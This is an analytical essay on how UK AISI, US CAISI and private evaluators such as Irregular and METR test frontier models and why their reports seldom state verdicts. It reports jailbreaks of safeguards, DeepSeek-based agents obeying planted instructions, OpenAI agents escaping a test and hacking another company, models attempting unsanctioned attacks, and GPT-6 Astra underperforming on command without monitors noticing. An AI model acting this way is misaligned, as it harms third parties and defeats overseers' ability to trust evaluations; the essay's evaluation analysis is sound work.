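The government institutes have had better access than most. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI that year, including prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. UK AISI's short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirmed that the institute had received "in-depth model access" but sent readers to the companies' own posts for more.

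A more serious problem with leaving readers to judge the scores is that much of the evidence about a model has to stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Other industries handle this by letting an independent auditor examine the private material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. When evidence is too dangerous to publish, only the company and the outsiders who have seen it can say what it means. UK AISI, for example, withheld its biology findings on Sonnet altogether, so readers had no scores to judge.

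### What happens after a bad result

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Two years earlier, UK AISI had argued in *Early lessons* that developers can use its feedback to strengthen their safeguards. Developers have done so in documented cases.

In July 2025 testers at CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They found two previously unknown security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then developed an exploit that worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

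UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025, it attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened them, the institute attacked again, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led the company to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules, or retrain its filters.

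Anthropic made a more far-reaching change. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers developed a universal jailbreak against its filters. The company redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that jailbreak.

These accounts come from the developers, who naturally want their partnerships with governments to look productive. But the accounts describe specific changes, and NIST also credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". They are good evidence against the claim in *Safety first?* that testing is meaningless without the power to block a release, because ChatGPT Agent became safer even though CAISI had no such power.

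But every problem the developers fixed in these examples was a flaw in a product or its safeguards, which engineers can often repair without disrupting the business. Neither company describes delaying a launch or withholding a model because of what an institute found. A developer may willingly spend a week on a filter and still refuse to give up three months of sales.

The public also can't tell what the developers left unfixed. OpenAI gives examples of the changes it made but does not account for every report it received. It does relay UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards had become "substantially" stronger by the end, so the public got a government institute's favourable judgement of a product from the company that made it.

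An institute could reveal more without deciding whether a model is safe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff. The evaluators would publish their recommendations, and the company would publish a reply stating which ones it would adopt and how, followed by regular progress reports. The company could still reject a recommendation, but only publicly. UK AISI could use the same system of published recommendations and replies for its ordinary tests, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker.

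### Developers who grade themselves

*Safety first?* compares the voluntary system to testing new drugs against standards the drug company wrote itself. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point with Boeing's 737 MAX. Regulators had let the company certify too much of its own work, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. An AI developer has the same conflict of interest when it both grades a model and decides whether to sell it.

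Developers may also choose whether anyone else tests their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (September 2026) listed possible questions for the companies, including whether they should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

UK AISI checks some of what developers claim, so companies' assessments of their own models don't go entirely unchecked. If a developer reports that a model is poor at hacking and the institute finds that it is good, readers can see the conflict. A disagreement about whether the model is safe is harder to see when only the developer publishes a judgment on that question.

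Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a whole company, including its unreleased models, its security and how it makes decisions. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how confident the auditor is in the conclusion.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through prompts and replies, and a few internal documents | Yes |
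| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, extensive internal documents, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years | All models in full, and any other area of concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and decisions to detect deliberate deception | No |

A government pre-deployment test takes about as long as a level 1 audit, but it focuses on the model rather than how the company makes decisions.

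The assurance levels separate an auditor's conclusion from the auditor's confidence in it. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, or with only limited assurance that they are good. This partly answers UK AISI's argument that the science is too immature for certification, since readers who see "limited assurance" would know that the auditor relied heavily on information from the company and might have missed something.

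The paper proposes leaving most audits to private firms supervised by the government, on the grounds that governments probably can't hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and that one institution might gain too much power over AI. But private auditors have their own conflict of interest if the company they examine pays them. The paper cites Enron, the American energy company whose auditors failed to stop an enormous fraud, as an example of what can happen when an auditor depends on a few large clients. UK AISI doesn't need developers' fees, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models.

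### Results without names

The first UK AISI report did not name the five models it tested, and the institute declined to reveal them when it announced the results, as Computer Weekly noted. A journalist couldn't find out which developer to ask about a bad result.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure about an assessment: nothing, the bare fact that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They argue that if evaluators publish nothing, the company faces no public pressure to deal with serious concerns. UK AISI's anonymous report gave far more detail than a bare statement that a test took place, but it left out the company's name, which such a statement would have included.

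One defence of not naming models is that the institute might lose access to them if it did. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testers have very little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, and often get only minimal access. UK AISI had particular reason to worry in spring 2024 because, according to *Safety first?*, three of the four major developers had not given it the early access it had requested to their latest models.

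Developers seem willing to tolerate being named in these reports. In late 2024 the institutes named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and reported that Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed. Over the following year, both companies expanded their work with the institutes and gave them some of the deepest access that any outside tester has described. But the reports didn't judge whether the models were safe, so they don't show how a developer would react to a bad verdict.

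A clear agreement about who controls the text would help. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control and let the company remove only sensitive information. The evaluator would then tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions. Under this arrangement, a company could not delete a finding just because it was embarrassing, and UK AISI would not have to choose between a named report and a candid one.

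### An institute that can't be wrong

If UK AISI reports that a model captured a simulated network in six of ten attempts, nothing that happens later can prove the report wrong. If it had instead concluded that the model's safeguards were adequate and criminals got past them within a week, Parliament could ask what the testers had missed. Parliament could also question a warning that had kept a harmless model off the market. Without such conclusions, outsiders struggle to tell whether the institute has good judgement, even though better judgement is one of the main things public money might buy.

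Members of Parliament can ask ministers about AI safety instead of relying on these reports. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government is that developers test their models robustly enough before release. UK AISI's published reports don't answer that question, though they are the obvious place to look.

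The usual reply is that a bad verdict misleads people more than no verdict does. Financial auditing lends this some support. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in that industry, because the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less.

Publishing verdicts might also make the institute timid. If a model it had cleared caused a disaster, the failure would be widely reported, whereas few people would hear about the benefits lost to a needless warning. An institute that wanted to protect its reputation could warn about nearly everything, and readers would learn to ignore its warnings.

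An institute can make a claim that others could prove wrong without certifying that a model is safe. Suppose UK AISI wrote that it expected a skilled attacker to need at least 20 hours to break a certain model's filters. If an independent researcher of similar skill then broke them in six, readers would know the estimate was too high. The institute would also need to state when the estimate stops applying. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to list its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold, and *Audit Cards* found that evaluations tended not to specify what would make them obsolete.

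### Whether a published grade would change anything

The critics' remedy can work only if publishing grades changes how developers behave. There is little evidence that it does, mainly because government institutes have published so few grades.

Brundage and colleagues plausibly argue that a trusted safety grade would let customers and insurers reward careful developers. Without one, customers can't easily tell a developer that spends money on safety from a careless one that makes the same promises for less. Manufacturers will volunteer and pay for testing if buyers avoid products without a trusted mark, as Underwriters Laboratories has shown with consumer products. Whether AI buyers would care as much is unknown, and many might accept a worse safety grade for a model that writes better code.

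OpenAI and Anthropic made their documented improvements after private reports, which shows that developers will fix some problems without public pressure. It doesn't show whether public pressure would have led them to fix more problems, or fix them sooner. When Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in June 2026, the government had already forced the model off the market, which is far stronger pressure than a poor grade.

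UK AISI could use the access it already has to test whether publicity makes developers fix weaknesses faster. It could choose some of the weaknesses it finds at random, tell developers in advance that it will publish whether those have been fixed, and keep the rest private. If developers fixed the first group faster, that would be evidence that publicity works, but it would not show whether a grade could persuade a company to delay a profitable model.

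## Reports that did state a judgement, and what they show

CAISI, the American institute, wrote its bluntest report about models it could test without asking anyone's permission. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

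With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had planted in their work. CAISI warned that these weaknesses, together with censorship in the models' answers, might put software developers, consumers and American national security at risk. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further when he announced the results, saying they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

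Lutnick's conclusion covered all foreign AI, but CAISI had tested only three foreign models, all from DeepSeek. Its results support the narrower claim that these models were much easier to misuse and hijack than the American ones it tested. How much that matters depends on the user. Hijacking is a serious risk for a company that lets DeepSeek read incoming email, because outsiders can plant instructions there, but a small one for a company that only uses it to summarise its own documents.

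CAISI also had instructions to look for some of these faults. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations where appropriate.

### Drier reports on later Chinese models

That December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the challenges in a hacking benchmark called Cybench, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On one of the two mathematics tests it scored 93.1%, the best result of all seven models in the comparison. The written findings mention that the model lagged in hacking and software engineering, but its top score in mathematics appears only in the table.

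CAISI again measured censorship, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. It also found that the model had less than a twentieth as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Popularity affects how many people a flaw could hurt, though it has little to do with what a model can do. The report contains no warning like the one about DeepSeek and no advice on whether to use the model.

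According to Digital Today, CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five areas in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the main result in its title. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

This figure looks reasonable, even though an American agency might be tempted to exaggerate the American lead. DeepSeek itself admitted to trailing by three to six months, and other estimates put the lead at about seven, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. However, a lag in months compares only ability. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-5 may be more dangerous than GPT-5 itself, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests and run it without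 filters.

UK AISI joined CAISI for the next report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and a few days before the company planned to publish the weights. The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

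Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI had used for Mythos Preview. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and captured the network once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. They also reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

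UK AISI had drawn nearly the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. One success in ten attempts proves that the ability exists, although the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI was no harsher about a Chinese model than it had been about an American one. It has also written favourably about open-weight models in general, saying that they "bring real benefits", such as letting users keep their data private and adapt a model to their own needs.

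### Zero Energy and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published its strongest judgement so far, about two OpenAI models. It had tested them on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak route for a model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they planted none in Zero Energy and planned the network's defences around the attacks they thought likely. UK AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reviewed the design.

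GPT-6.2 Astra captured the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though UK AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts. Even in so small a sample, 12 successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model with a true rate below about 78% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding every time.

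The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while one by GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Both models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which UK AISI had never seen a model do on its ranges.

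Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the exercise was easier than a real attack. The network had automatic security controls, but no security staff were monitoring it or responding. It was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, but without passwords. UK AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and warned that the results therefore do not reflect how the public versions perform.

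Constantin reported that UK AISI concluded its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's Critical threshold. A model can meet that threshold by satisfying either of two conditions. According to Thesis9, UK AISI pointed to the second, the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

OpenAI's own evidence mostly concerned the first condition, finding unknown flaws. When OpenAI announced the rating for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, it said the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain a malicious web page. UK AISI's test added a different kind of evidence, so its agreement is more useful than a repeat of OpenAI's tests would have been.

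UK AISI also needed more than a score to agree with OpenAI. It had to decide that a network nobody is defending counts as a hardened target, and that the attack was complete "end to end" even though the setup error had let the models skip much of the initial break-in. A reader with stricter criteria could accept every number in the report and still reject the conclusion.

However, OpenAI wrote the threshold for Critical, and UK AISI published no threshold of its own. If OpenAI's definition is too strict, a model could be extremely dangerous without reaching Critical, and UK AISI's agreement on the grade would not correct that.

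UK AISI's judgement also doesn't cover the harder half of OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, which was that the safeguards were good enough. UK AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the test couldn't confirm that they work.

UK AISI's judgement also came late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the public had been using the model for almost three months when UK AISI backed the rating. The delay for GPT-6.2 Astra was two weeks.

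### The cyber agency gives its opinion

On the same day, the NCSC published its own interpretation of what the result meant for real organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, and that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

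The NCSC also expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and advised organisations to install security updates within hours rather than days.

This is a judgement with a stated degree of confidence, and UK AISI could have written it from the same evidence. But the two bodies divide the work. UK AISI wrote earlier in 2026 that it tracks progress in hacking to help governments prepare, and then works with organisations such as the NCSC, "who publish advice to businesses". So the people who might be attacked get an official opinion about the danger. Neither body told the public whether OpenAI should have released the models, because advising businesses on their defences is a separate job from judging a developer's decision.

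### What private evaluators were willing to conclude

Irregular, a private company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that using the model for attacks "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Irregular has no more power over OpenAI than UK AISI does.

Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Along the way, Astra found several unknown flaws in widely used products, including one that let it run commands on a database server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. (The difficulty labels are predictions, and not very good ones. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones.)

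Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection, which Zero Energy could not test. Astra succeeded at 52% of these tasks and Sol at 51%. If that result holds outside the test, the newer model is much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, which supports the NCSC's view that defenders could often catch it.

Irregular added that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". UK AISI's evidence for the Critical rating was an attack on a hardened target. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two used different targets and nobody has settled how secure a system must be to count as hardened. Irregular did not discuss OpenAI's rating. A reader might reasonably doubt that Astra was Critical from Irregular's report alone, but would probably accept the rating after reading UK AISI's.

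There is another reason to trust Irregular's successes more than its failures. OpenAI reported in the *Safety overview* that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nothing suggests that it did so for Irregular.

In its report, Irregular thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing, and an evaluator that hopes to work with a developer again has a reason to be polite. Irregular still published an unwelcome conclusion about how attackers could use Astra. OpenAI had already given Astra its highest danger grade, which made publishing that conclusion less risky for Irregular.

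METR made a bolder judgement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too.

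In a separate review that month, METR judged that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR was publicly contradicting a developer that controlled both the data on the subject and how much of it readers could see. Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion, but they know about the redactions, so they can trust the conclusion a little less.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations about future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the statement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

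### What each explanation predicts

If one of the proposed reasons for withholding verdicts were the main one, it should also explain when evaluators do give an opinion.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The science is too immature | Evaluators with similar evidence also hold back, and the exceptions are findings of danger |
| Tests are too short | Judgements follow long tests, or concern models that are already public |
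| A tester is not a regulator | Bodies without legal power publish no judgements |
| Institutes depend on developers for access | Institutes are blunter about developers whose permission they don't need |
| Politics | Bluntness depends on which country a developer comes from |
| Findings must stay secret | A judgement appears only if the evidence can appear with it |

UK AISI, Irregular and METR all reached worrying conclusions: a model had reached a danger threshold, could threaten real systems, or came from a company whose progress was faster than it had admitted. None of them certified anything as safe, as one would expect if danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. UK AISI's methods had also improved. By December 2026 it had a range that roughly matched the wording of OpenAI's threshold, and it had nothing like that in 2024. But Irregular called the risk "meaningful" based on much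 the same sort of evidence that UK AISI usually publishes without such a conclusion, so immature science can't be the whole reason reports rarely state a judgement.

Limited testing time is a poor explanation for why reports rarely state a judgement. Constantin reported that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and the institute reached its strongest judgement from those four days of testing. The five anonymous models of May 2024 were already public, so neither a launch deadline nor the secrecy that protects unreleased products can explain the institute's silence about them.

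UK AISI's lack of legal power over developers may explain what kind of judgement it was willing to give. The institute has long said that it can check a developer's claims, and OpenAI had already claimed that the model was Critical. Setting its own threshold, or telling OpenAI to hold the model back, would have looked much more like regulation. But the lack of power cannot explain why the institute backed a rating in December 2026 and not in 2024, because it had no more power in 2026 than before.

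CAISI, the American institute, may move closer to yes-or-no decisions through government purchasing. According to NIST, it has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A buyer eventually has to accept or reject a product, but that decision would be about what the government should use, not what the public may have.

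An evaluator can keep dangerous or commercially valuable details secret and still state its judgement. METR reached a conclusion from evidence that readers mostly couldn't see. Irregular left out the technical details of flaws that might still exist in people's systems, which did little to weaken its overall assessment. Secrecy may better explain the lack of judgements in biology, where even a short conclusion could tell a novice which model to use. All the judgements on particular models described here concern hacking, except for CAISI's on censorship and misuse.

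### Access and politics

UK AISI did not name the models in its May 2024 report. Its dependence on developers explains this better than testing time does, because the institute was still trying to get early access to their next models. This motive is plausible but undocumented.

By 2026 the institute was taking more risks in what it published. After one of its agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model would attack surrounding computers instead of solving its assigned task. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to do this in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, and it called Astra its "most aligned model to date". The same month, UK AISI published simulations of unsanctioned attacks that ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra trying to plant malicious code far more often than Sol.

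The tests used different scenarios, so both results could be correct. UK AISI's result was still embarrassing for OpenAI, which had just praised the new model's restraint. Yet in November OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so an unflattering report about a named model evidently did not end UK AISI's access to the next one, at least at this company.

The reports on Chinese models are harder to interpret, because either of two facts could have made CAISI willing to write so bluntly. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, and the American government regards China as a rival.

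The later reports are weak evidence that independence from a developer isn't enough to make an institute blunt. CAISI still didn't need a Chinese developer's permission in December 2025 or July 2026, but its reports on the two Kimi models contain nothing like the warning about DeepSeek. UK AISI, which also had no pre-release access to Moonshot's model to lose, wrote about Kimi K3 in much the same terms as it had about Mythos Preview. The DeepSeek report came soon after the White House had told CAISI to look for censorship, and a cabinet secretary promoted it as an argument against foreign AI. Politics seems to explain that report's tone better than independence does, though CAISI could run the tests without an agreement because the model's weights were open.

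The choice of which models to name supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, CAISI published the scores of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 beside Kimi K2 Thinking's, although OpenAI and Anthropic already had access agreements. The July 2026 report on Kimi K3 includes the leading American models without naming them. The month before, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' abilities. The access agreements could still be part of the reason, since UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards disabled, and access to those versions might have stricter terms. But UK AISI had published named results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same range that spring.

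A judgement about a Chinese model is also easier for the American government to use. Policymakers in Washington are debating whether to restrict these models, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that neither banning them nor ignoring their national security risks would serve American interests. Officials can cite a Chinese model's poor result in that debate, whereas a poor result for an American model is a problem for a company they want to succeed.

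### Evidence that would settle more of this

This evidence comes from about half a dozen reports by four evaluators, and the reports differ in several ways at once. Zero Energy was a harder test than its predecessors, produced an overwhelming result, and concerned a model whose developer had already announced the grade. Any of these might explain why UK AISI took a position. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are successive models from the same company, so they are closer to one case than two.

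A bigger problem is that the public sees only the judgements evaluators chose to publish. An institute that always checks developers' ratings honestly would publish its agreement with OpenAI, but so would one that publishes only its agreements. The Zero Energy report is therefore no evidence of whether UK AISI would contradict a developer.

UK AISI could publish its private assessments against developers' thresholds for models that have since been withdrawn or overtaken, since this would do much less commercial harm. If it had agreed with the developer every time, it would have had no disagreements to hide, but several unpublished disagreements would make the case that it avoids offending developers much stronger.

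The drafts that UK AISI writes before each test would show who decides whether a report gives a rating. If early drafts contained ratings that were later removed, the comments on those drafts should show whether scientists, lawyers, ministers or the developer objected. If no draft ever contained a rating, the institute probably had a policy of not giving them, and the quality of the evidence in each case hardly mattered.

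The terms of the access agreements would also help explain why verdicts are missing. A clause that lets a developer veto conclusions would be an obvious explanation. If there is no such clause, a formal veto can be ruled out, though staff might still soften a report because they were worried about access for the next test.

CAISI's strong warning about DeepSeek could reflect politics or the fact that CAISI didn't depend on the developer for access. Testing an open-weight model from a friendly country could help show which explanation is right. Mistral, a French company, publishes models that anyone can download. If CAISI found weak safeguards in one of them and warned about it just as strongly, independence from the developer would look like the reason. A neutral report of the same weakness would suggest that politics had shaped the DeepSeek warning.

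A public disagreement about a rating would be the most revealing case. For example, a developer might grade its new model High, and UK AISI might announce that it rated the model Critical based on its own tests. The institute would be telling customers that the company had underestimated a danger, and the company could respond by refusing to share its next model. METR's criticism of Anthropic comes close, but METR is not part of a government and was disputing a risk report, not a grade. If UK AISI published such a disagreement and still received the developer's next model before release, it would have much less reason to fear publishing another.
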